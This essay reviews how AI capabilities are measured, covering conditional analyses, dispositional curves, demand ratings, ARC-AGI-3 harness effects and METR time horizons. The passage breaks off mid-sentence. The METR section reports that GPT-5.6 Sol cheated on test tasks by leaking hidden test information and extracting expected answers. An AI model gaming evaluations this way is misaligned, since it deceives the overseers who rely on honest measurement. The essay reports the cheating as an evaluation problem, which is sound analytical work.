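Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, set aside claims about users and adapt the conditional analysis to models. They identify a language model with the mathematical function at its core, which takes a list of text fragments, called tokens, and gives every possible next token a score. Everything else belongs to the background conditions, including the way software splits text into tokens, the rule for picking the next token from the scores, and the prompt. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. Testers vary the other pieces between evaluations, so it makes sense to count only what they hold fixed as part of the model. On this view, GPT-3.5 was the same model with or without commas in the numbers, but it was working in different conditions.

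The tester also has to decide what counts as doing the task. When the task is adding two-digit numbers, Harding and Sharadin call each pair of numbers a query, and success means giving their sum. The same query can be written as different prompts, such as "What is 23 + 34?" and "Give the sum of 23 and 34."

Harding and Sharadin think people in machine learning already work with an analysis of capability, though they rarely state it. On this orthodox view, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across the queries. The reliability requirement rules out a program that ignores its input and produces random tokens. Such a program could produce a correct proof by chance, but nobody would say it can prove theorems. The orthodox view also allows a model to keep a capability that a bad prompt hides, just as a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries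 keeps that ability when someone dims the lights.

They object that reliable success can be a coincidence. The man may have memorised the labels of these vases, or he may sort them by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the shabbiest. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, but largely through similar shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its accuracy fell on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

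To exclude coincidences, they add a conditional. On their account, a model can do a task if and only if there are background conditions in which this conditional reliably holds across the queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at the task, then the output succeeds.

Being "directed at the task" takes the place of trying. Harding and Sharadin use "try" for convenience and don't claim that models have intentions. The explanation has to correctly predict how the output would change in other circumstances. Their test is whether the output changes when the tester alters something relevant to the task and stays the same when the tester alters something irrelevant.

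Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "what is" with "what is the sum of" should not. Now suppose the prompt first tells the model to reply 57 whatever the question is. The answer is still correct, but it stays at 57 when the numbers change, so the model wasn't trying to add. If the prompt instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and 57 happens to come out, the answer will probably change when the tester merely rewords the question. That output fails the other half of the test. (The change to the numbers has to alter the right answer. Going from 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 would show nothing.)

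The full procedure for deciding whether a model can do a task is as follows:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many queries.
2. Run the queries under several sets of background conditions.
3. Apply the test for trying, fixed in advance, to every output, and discard the outputs that fail it.
4. See how often the remaining outputs succeed. If the model succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it can do the task. If there is no such set, it can't.

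Harding and Sharadin give no figure for "reliably" because it depends on the task. For something harmful, such as hate speech, even one success may be a concern. They also warn that the evidence is weaker when the model tries on only a narrow range of queries. For example, if a model attempts only three sums out of a hundred and gets all three right, that is weak evidence that it can do sums.

### What the analysis implies for training and comparison

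The distinction between trying and succeeding helps explain how different interventions affect a model. Companies train models on human preferences partly so that they refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly reduces how often a model tries harmful tasks and leaves its chance of success when it tries about the same. Their evidence is that the training changes the model relatively little, that a small amount of further training can undo it, and that suitable prompts get round it. Among prompting methods, worked examples help a model try the right task, while asking it to reason step by step raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

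A content filter that blocks every harmful reply leaves the model's generic ability intact, but the filtered product lacks the ability in use. Similarly, a vase in bubble wrap is still breakable, although nobody can break it while it is wrapped. It is also possible to have an ability in use without the generic ability. A man who has memorised the labels of an auctioneer's vases can do his job if he never meets a new vase, even though he can't detect forgeries in general. Similarly, a user with a fixed set of questions might be just as content with a model that had memorised the answers.

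The analysis implies that a comparison should test each model in the conditions that suit it best. The same prompt may hold one model back more than another, just as a dim room is a greater handicap to someone with poor eyesight. HELM, a well-known evaluation project from Stanford, instead used the same prompts for every model and deliberately avoided "model-specific incantations". The International Network lets prompts differ, which agrees with the analysis. A tester could find a prompt that gives the answer away, but the test for trying excludes such cases, because a model that copies an answer from its prompt isn't directed at the task.

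A comparison on these terms is fair only to the extent that testers search equally hard for each model's best prompts. If engineers spend a month looking for the best conditions for one model and an afternoon on another, the results partly reflect the difference in effort. Harding and Sharadin explain what testers should look for but don't specify how long they should search.

### Objections to the conditional analysis

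Harding and Sharadin raise a serious problem for their own account. If training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, it would seem natural to say that the model can no longer produce any. But it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They respond by borrowing an amendment from Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, which requires that some suitable action be practically available to the model. For a language model, they suggest, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as doing it. The perfectly trained model then lacks the ability, while an ordinary one keeps it because some prompts still make hate speech likely. The repair is reasonable, although it makes what a model can do depend partly on what it is likely to do.

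The test for trying has a different weakness. A model that multiplies whenever someone asks it to add will change its answer when the numbers change and keep it when the wording changes. The test therefore counts it as trying to add, although the best explanation of its output is that it is multiplying. Wittgenstein's pupil, who writes 1004 after 1000 when told to add 2, is a similar case that is harder to dismiss. His mistakes are perfectly regular. If a different rule explains them better, then under the definition he isn't trying to add 2 and his wrong answers don't count against his ability to do so, whereas under the test he is trying and they do count. The definition and the test diverge more as errors become more systematic.

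Discarding outputs can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 got 75.6% of long sums right with plain digits and 97.8% with commas. Commas don't change the sum, so an answer that changes when someone adds them fails the test, and the tester discards it as a non-attempt. Suppose the model got every sum right with commas that it got right without them. Then about 22 answers in every 100 were wrong without commas and right with them, and the tester would discard them all. At least 97% of the remaining plain-digit answers would be correct, but a user who typed plain digits would still get a wrong total about one time in four.

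Harding and Sharadin could reply that the wrong answers were failures of performance, since the model's success with commas shows that it can add. They also recommend reporting how often a model tries, and a discard rate of 22% would alert a careful reader. But sensitivity to irrelevant changes often makes a system unreliable. If a procedure treats that sensitivity as a sign of not trying, the success rate leaves out the failures that a user most needs to know about.

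They concede that behaviour alone can't settle which explanation is best. Two capabilities may produce the same outputs in every condition, and for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the second half of the test can't be applied. In such cases they suggest examining the model's internal computation. This may eventually help, but it turns the claim that a model can do a task into a hypothesis about the model's workings, which is much harder for a user to check than a technique.

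### From one conditional to a curve

A golfer is more likely to miss a putt from ten feet than from two, so the most useful statement about his putting gives his chance of success at each distance. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing AI systems this way. It defines a disposition as a stable property that concerns what would happen in certain conditions. Ryle had said that calling a glass brittle lets us infer how it would behave and doesn't describe a hidden event. Voudouris and colleagues also require a causal basis, so something in the system must combine with something in its situation to produce the behaviour. Dispositions must also come in degrees, and it must be possible to compare two systems that nobody has tested in identical conditions.

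Testers don't need to know what the causal basis is. An engineer can find the force at which a type of glass breaks without a theory of its molecular structure, by holding the glass constant and varying the force. In the same way, a tester holds the AI system constant and varies the task. The aim is to find this function:

p(v | π, θ)

Here p stands for probability, v for the behaviour of interest, such as giving the right total, and the vertical bar for "given". π stands for the features of the situation that affect the behaviour, such as the number of digits in a sum. θ stands for the properties of the system that combine with those features to produce the behaviour, and nobody observes it directly. In item response theory θ was a single ability, but here it may include several. The whole expression is the probability that this system behaves in this way in this situation.

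Voudouris and colleagues say that to find the function, testers should first state exactly which system they are testing, since a model with a content filter has different dispositions from the model alone. They should then propose which features make a task difficult and find a way to measure those features that doesn't depend on the system's performance. After these steps, they should vary the features and record how the probability of success changes.

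Voudouris and colleagues use multi-step arithmetic as an illustration. They suppose that success depends on the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the complexity of the carrying. A tester would write problems covering many combinations of the three, give each kind to the same system repeatedly, and map the success rate for each combination. Success might drop sharply after a certain number of steps, decline gradually as the numbers get longer, or depend on carrying only in long sums. A tester who wanted a single number could report the greatest number of steps at which the system still succeeds with high probability. Voudouris and colleagues offer this as a toy design and report no results. Bie and colleagues' addition tests come close to it for one feature, the length of the numbers.

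### One model, several averages

An invented example shows what such a map adds to a benchmark score. Suppose model A adds four-digit numbers correctly 88% of the time, six-digit numbers 50% of the time and eight-digit numbers 12% of the time. It would score 50% on a benchmark split evenly between four-digit and eight-digit questions. The same model would score 69% if three quarters of the questions had four digits (three quarters of 88 plus one quarter of 12).

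Now add model B, which also succeeds half the time at six digits but whose accuracy changes more slowly with length.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success at four digits | 88% | 62% |
| Success at six digits | 50% | 50% |
| Success at eight digits | 12% | 38% |
| Score, half four-digit and half eight-digit | 50% | 50% |
| Score, three quarters four-digit | 69% | 56% |
| Score, three quarters eight-digit | 31% | 44% |

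The benchmark's makers can put either model ahead, or produce a tie, by choosing the mix of questions, which doesn't affect the curves.

Voudouris and colleagues make the same point with an example in which people with no theory of heat want to know how hot a cup of tea is. They dip in some glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with one mark on it, then a piece of chocolate and a couple of hands. They count how many liquids pass the mark, whether the chocolate melts and who flinches. Five of the eight indicators respond, so they report the tea's temperature as 62.5%. The figure tends to rise with the temperature, but it also depends on which indicators they happened to use. Voudouris and colleagues think a score of 62.5% on a collection of competition mathematics problems is much the same kind of figure.

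This criticism is unfair to some benchmarks. If three quarters of a firm's sums are four-digit and one quarter are eight-digit, 69% is the proportion of its work that model A will get right, and the firm doesn't need the curve until its work changes. The criticism applies when people treat the score as a description of the model rather than of its success on that mix.

A single point on the curve can mislead too. Models A and B have the same "ability" if that means the length at which they succeed half the time, but they are very different for a user who needs 95% of sums right. If both curves keep the same S shape, model A meets that standard at three digits, while model B is only about 78% accurate even at one digit.

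More generally, each point on a curve is an average over everything the tester left out of π. GPT-3.5 nearly always got sums wrong when the total had an extra digit, and usually got the rest right. A curve of its accuracy by length alone would average the two kinds together. Voudouris and colleagues accept that there is no good theory yet of what makes tasks hard for AI systems, and they compare the present state of evaluation to early work on thermometers. Until there is one, a map of success against difficulty is better than a single average, but it may contain many smaller averages of the same kind.

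### Difficulty and the systems that fail

Item response theory relates success to difficulty, but the way most AI researchers use it may not supply the curve. Voudouris and colleagues object that, in this use, a question's difficulty is just whatever value best accounts for which systems got it wrong. Two questions may have the same difficulty although one demands obscure knowledge and the other a long calculation. The value also doesn't help anyone write a new question of the same difficulty. And if researchers add stronger systems to the data, the estimates for the old systems may change, even though the systems themselves are the same.

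In practice, the choice of systems affects the gaps between difficulties, because benchmark data seldom fit the Rasch model exactly, as Ho and colleagues found. If the model did fit exactly, the last complaint wouldn't apply, because the gaps would be the same whichever systems took the test, apart from sampling error.

Voudouris and colleagues do not object to the equations themselves. One version of item response theory, the linear logistic test model, computes the difficulty of each question as a weighted sum of stated features, such as the number of digits and carries. A tester who knows the weights can calculate the difficulty of a sum that no system has yet attempted. If a long sum turns out to be easier than the model predicts, the hypothesis about what makes sums hard is wrong. When difficulty only summarises past failures, it gives no such prediction for a question to contradict.

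Their account is much closer to the measurement reading than to the technique reading. They complain, for example, that studies of whether an AI system helps people do something dangerous depend on the participants' skill, motivation and teamwork at least as much as on the system. Those influences distort the result if the aim is to measure a property of the system. A technique claim, however, has to include the user's skill. A study in which novices failed and experts succeeded would therefore be a poor measurement of the model but would support two good technique claims, one about novices and one about experts.

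### Capability and propensity

Voudouris and colleagues distinguish capabilities from propensities. A capability is a disposition that varies with the demands of the task, which make a behaviour harder, and a propensity is one that varies with incentives, which make it more or less attractive. Whether a system can plan a cyberattack depends on how many steps the attack needs and how new the weakness it exploits is. Whether the system tends to help with one may depend on how the user justifies the request, how urgent it seems and whether anyone appears to be watching. The formula p(v | π, θ) covers both, with π containing task demands for a capability and incentives for a propensity.

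The distinction fills a gap in the technique reading, which barely covers what an agent does without being asked. It is also consistent with Harding and Sharadin's view that training a model to refuse changes how often it tries. But inability and disinclination are hard to separate in a test. If a model gives a useless answer to a dangerous question, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model was unable to do better or disinclined to.

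Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a different shape for the curve of a propensity. More capability never hurts, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. Take a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Success requires a level of caution within a band, which they describe with this formula:

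P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the system's level of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, and a controls how steeply success falls at the edges. A scales the probability to 1 in the middle of the band. If there is no upper limit, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary S-shaped curve for a capability. The band can be wide or narrow. A system with a slight preference for red will wrongly choose a red pot with $100 over a blue one with $101, but it will choose the blue pot if it holds $200.

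Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They gave twelve models instructions that pushed them towards one extreme or the other, at seven levels of strength. In most cases the measured propensity followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9, although some models barely responded to instructions to be more introverted or extraverted. Because a sentence in the prompt can change a propensity so much, the propensity seems to be a property of the model and its prompt together. The questions described imaginary choices, so a model that avoids risk in them may behave differently when it is spending real money.

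### How well demand ratings predict success

The practical test of the dispositional account is whether a task's demands predict which systems will succeed at it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt at this test. It uses 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one kind of demand from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven concern thinking skills, such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's minds, and five concern areas of knowledge. The last two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual a question is, which affects whether a model could have memorised it, and how much work it contains. Ten easy additions are harder to get entirely right than one, but they require no more skill. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

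GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings agreed on by five people. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models. The strongest was OpenAI's o1, which has since been superseded. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale.

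Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and an average accuracy of 62% on the relevant questions. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the hardest questions many times would bring the accuracy below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. The invented example showed the same effect, though its digits have a natural unit and levels on a rubric do not. Zhou and colleagues call their scales ratio scales, but good agreement between raters doesn't show that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

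For each model, they trained a separate statistical program on that model's successes and failures to estimate the chance of a right answer from a question's 19 ratings alone. They compared it with two programs that used the question's text, one a language model trained further for this task and the other based on word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers. The standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a program gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The reported scores are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

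| What was new to the program | Demand ratings | Language model with further training | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions only | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| The whole task | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar kinds of question, the 19 ratings did as well as a trained language model that could read the text, and the program using them took seconds to train rather than hundreds of hours. The ratings' main advantage was on unfamiliar material. The estimated probabilities were also close to actual success rates, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. A benchmark average gives every question the same chance of success, so it can't distinguish questions a model is likely to answer correctly from those it isn't.

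These are good results, but they support the dispositional account only indirectly. The program could combine the ratings in any way that worked, so its success shows that demands help predict failure, but doesn't show that each ability acts as a threshold on its own scale. The ratings' advantage over the language model with further training also shrank for the strongest model, o1. On new benchmarks, the figures were 0.710 and 0.704 for o1, compared with 0.826 and 0.740 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline on new material to a lack of very hard questions and to benchmarks that cover quite different demands. The lack of very hard questions would presumably be a bigger problem with later models, since they would fail fewer questions.

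Romero-Alvarado and colleagues added propensities to the same kind of predictor and tested it on six existing benchmarks. This made no significant difference when the predictor had already seen questions from the same benchmark. When the whole benchmark was new, AUROC rose by an average of 0.019, with gains for ten of the twelve models. The improvement is probably real but small. However, the benchmarks were ordinary exams and reasoning tests, and a model's tendencies may matter more in a long job with real choices.

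A further worry is that one language model rates the demands that other language models face. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, answer that the rating model only applies rubrics that people wrote, and that its ratings agree well with those of human experts. That deals with circularity. But it also means that the ratings reflect what people find demanding. A person would give 8302080 and 8,302,080 the same rating for quantitative reasoning, although the commas made a large difference to GPT-3.5. (José Hernández-Orallo is an author of all four of these works on dispositions and demands, so a test by an unconnected group would be valuable.)

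Prunty and colleagues compare a capability to an athlete's high jump. Knowing that she can clear two metres lets a coach predict how she will do at a new height. Knowing that she has cleared 85% of her attempts helps only if the coach also knows how high the bars were. They applied the idea to office work, using profiles of six AI systems and a survey of 410 employees in six fields. Rating every task an employee does would have taken too long, so they asked the employees how important each capability was to their work. The answers don't show how much of a capability the work requires, since a job may depend heavily on memory but need only an ordinary amount of it. The resulting scores can suggest which system to try first for a job but can't show that it will do the work adequately, and Prunty and colleagues recommend a pilot before anyone relies on it.

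## How prompts, tools and budgets change the score

Zhou and colleagues could predict many of a model's successes from the demands of each question. But a score also depends on conditions the tester sets, such as what the model may remember and how much it may spend. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games under one setup and 99.9% on the same set under another.

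### From a model to a number

The games belong to a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on it, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action at a time, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to teach the basic moves. *Schema* (2026), a paper on exploring unknown environments, lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for the foundation's own tests and 55 private ones for competitions. Both Astra scores come from the semi-private set.

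The tester first chooses a model and its settings. Astra has six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much work it does before replying. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for each level, ranging from 17.5% to 62.7% under the first arrangement.

The official leaderboard uses the same prompt for every model, as the news site The Decoder reported when the benchmark came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that models are not told how ARC Prize will score them. Since the score depends on using few actions, a prompt that asks for as few as possible might help a model that explores more than it needs to.

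The harness controls what the model sees at each turn. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so it can use earlier information only if the harness sends it again. The two Astra scores differ mainly because of what the harness sent the model.

By default, ARC Prize leaves off tools such as web search and code execution. It also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and model the patrols, then a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

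A budget can end a run early or rule out an expensive setting. On the first ARC-AGI benchmark, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. ARC Prize's testing policy still states a cap of $10,000 a run. All twelve reported Astra runs cost more, from about $17,000 to about $50,000, so enforcing the cap would have stopped every one early.

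The number of attempts matters because models do not play the same way every time. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once. Nobody can tell from one run how much a second would differ, so a gap of a point or two between configurations may be due to chance.

The grading rule for ARC-AGI-3 compares the model's actions on each level with a human baseline. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the penalty is quadratic, so a player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only a quarter of the credit. If the baseline is 20 actions, a player who takes 25 gets 64%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning before a move without lowering its score.

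The score also depends on how the human baseline is set. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level, which leaves out everyone who gave up. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The final score is the mean of the game scores, and later levels carry more weight within each game. Two systems can therefore complete the same number of levels and score differently. If every game has six levels, a system that plays the first three perfectly in each game scores below 50%, while one that plays half the games perfectly and fails the rest scores exactly 50%.

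### Astra under two harnesses

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's company designed for long conversations. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

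| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

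The two headline scores come from different effort levels. When the effort level is the same, the scores differ by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the harness matters far more than the effort level. Astra with no extra reasoning in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

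Higher effort levels also tended to make runs cheaper, probably because a model that works out a game sooner needs fewer turns. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. The Standard harness therefore cost more and produced a worse result, so a budget does not buy performance at a fixed rate.

OpenAI had described the likely cause two months earlier. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had done surprisingly badly on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI found that the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the oldest messages disappeared too. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol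 produced about a sixth as much output. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, and it didn't publish separate figures for the two changes. But ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself and found a difference in the same direction, so the effect is hard to attribute to a company choosing favourable settings.

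### Why ARC Prize compares models on the Standard harness

ARC Prize calls the Standard harness its "apples-to-apples" comparison because every company's model uses the same interface. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve a game and leaves the model to choose what to write down. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, should be able to win the games under these conditions. That belief explains why a high score on this harness would impress ARC Prize, but it doesn't show that the harness is equally fair to every existing model.

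There is good reason to restrict harnesses, because an engineer who knows the games can build the solution into the software, and the score then reflects the engineer's knowledge of the games. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% on the public games for a harness into which the foundation deliberately put as much human intelligence as it could. Another of the foundation's entries scored 5.2%, even though it had memory and could run code.

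OpenAI's settings differ from a harness made for the benchmark because they work for any long conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a reply from François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, who ruled out such harnesses but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He admitted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he thinks is acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

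"Like for like" can mean giving models the same interface, as the Standard harness does, or giving each an interface that suits it, which Harding and Sharadin prefer. If OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, removing that reasoning may lower their scores more than those of a rival model trained differently. But using the same interface is much easier to check, because nobody can be sure that each model had its best one.

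The worst comparison, made in many reports, sets Astra's 99.9% with the adapter beside Sol's official 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW admits its own launch coverage did this. On the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gap. Similarly, in a statement on OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, says that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but doesn't mention that this result came from the adapter.

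### How METR computes a time horizon

On ARC-AGI-3, the harness produced most of the difference in scores. In METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, changing the grading rule changed the result even though the model, tasks and harness stayed the same.

METR reports a time horizon instead of a percentage. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice, while most people have some idea of how much a person can do in an hour. Drawing on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and its other notes, the procedure is roughly as follows:

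1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which mostly concern software, machine learning and computer security. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. If it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. METR chooses a harness for the new model and corrects spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model several times on each test task, up to a limit on tokens and time.
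3. Programs and people look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR settles how to score them.
4. A computer finds the curve that best relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its assumptions:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and p is the model's chance of completing it. The computer estimates h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are (h/t)^β.

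Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. On a one-hour task the odds of success are 4 to 1, or 80%, and on a 16-hour task they are 1 to 4, or 20%. The 80% time horizon is therefore one hour. With β at 0.5 and the same h, the success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is only 15 minutes.

The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families. METR gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get an interval for h, METR repeatedly resamples the families, tasks and attempts, recalculates h each time and sees how much it varies.

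This is close to the formula of item response theory, but it bases a task's difficulty on how long people take rather than on which AI systems fail. Adding a new system to the data therefore can't change a task's difficulty, which resolves one complaint of Voudouris and colleagues. Human time is still an imperfect guide to what a model finds hard. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had roughly even odds only on the rest.

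### Three time horizons for one model

In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated on its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy, instead of solving the task as intended. In some tasks, Sol made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

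A model's measured success rate depends on how testers score runs in which it cheats. Suppose a model tries a long task ten times, solving it honestly twice, failing honestly three times and cheating five times. Its success rate is 20% if the tester counts cheating as failure and 70% if the tester counts it as success. If the tester discards the cheating runs, the rate is 40%, because two of the remaining five succeeded. Discarding them assumes that the model would have succeeded at the same rate in those runs if it hadn't cheated.

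For Sol, the three treatments produced these results:

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the runs | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities, because the result depends too heavily on which cheating attempts it detects and how it scores them. Its page on time horizons also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, none of which would take a person more than 30 hours. The two larger figures are therefore extrapolations. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the resulting interval extends to about five and a half years of full-time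 work. Even 11.3 hours is too high under METR's rule if the reviewers missed some of the cheating, because each missed case counts as a success.

METR adds that the harness prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A clearer prohibition on cheating might therefore have produced a different time horizon under the same grading rule.

How to score runs in which the model cheated depends on the question. Harding and Sharadin would discard them because the model was not directed at the task, but for Sol this would leave too little evidence to support a useful number. A firm that wants working software should count them as failures, since it cannot use code that passes the tests without working. Someone who wants to know whether a model can find holes in a secured system would count many of them as successes at that separate task.

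METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems and would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgement may well be right, but it relied little on the time horizon and mainly on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Choices in the calculation

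The calculation can change the horizon even when everyone agrees which runs succeeded. In March 2026, METR fitted a range of reasonable curves to Claude Opus 4.6's results. The choice of curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, which might have been in a model's training data, reduced the 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thinks most of that drop came from a few optimization tasks at which this model is unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

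Improving a model's record can lower its horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although its 80% horizon almost doubled. The real data included a few failures on very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower and moved its halfway point towards longer tasks. METR (2026) explains that a curve with only two adjustable values can't fit its top and bottom separately, so doing better on hard tasks can likewise lower the 80% horizon.

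METR replies that most reasonable alternatives to its analysis give results within the published intervals, and that the selection of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis does. This is a fair defence of the broad trend, but it helps less when comparing two models whose intervals overlap. The measure can also fall when performance improves, which makes it a strange way to judge which of two similar models is better.

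### Different wordings and different theories

Rewording the questions can also change a score, even if the harness, budget and grading rule stay the same. *Measuring the Machine* found that replacing a single phrase could shift a model's answers. Jo and Wilson tested rewording on a larger scale, with seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Their eight tasks included choosing which of two words comes first in the alphabet and which of two sentences is sarcastic. They asked each question in its original form and in 20 other versions, some with the answer options in a different order.

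On some tasks, accuracy with the original wording was as much as 15 percentage points above or below the average across the reworded versions. On the rhyming task, the original wording lowered accuracy for one Llama model and raised it for one Qwen model and one Gemma model. On questions about causes, rewording reversed the ranking within two pairs of models. In a smaller test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which have since been superseded, the shifts were mostly smaller, at up to about 8 points for recommending films and somewhat more for graduate-level science.

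Jo and Wilson also report that performance on a single question varied by 10 to 50 points across wordings, but chance could account for that whole range if the models gave only one reply to each version, as their description suggests. Each reply would then score either 0 or 100. A model that gets a question right half the time whatever the wording would average 50, so its replies would vary from that average by 50 points. One that is right 95% of the time would show a variation of about 10 points. One of the printed examples also changes the question, because it replaces "beer" with "bear" as an alternative to "wear", and both "bear" and "wear" rhyme with "declare". The 15-point shifts are harder to explain by chance, since they are averages across well over a hundred questions.

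Jo and Wilson describe the usual practice of averaging correct answers as a theory of capability borrowed from human testing, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. For AI systems they expand it:

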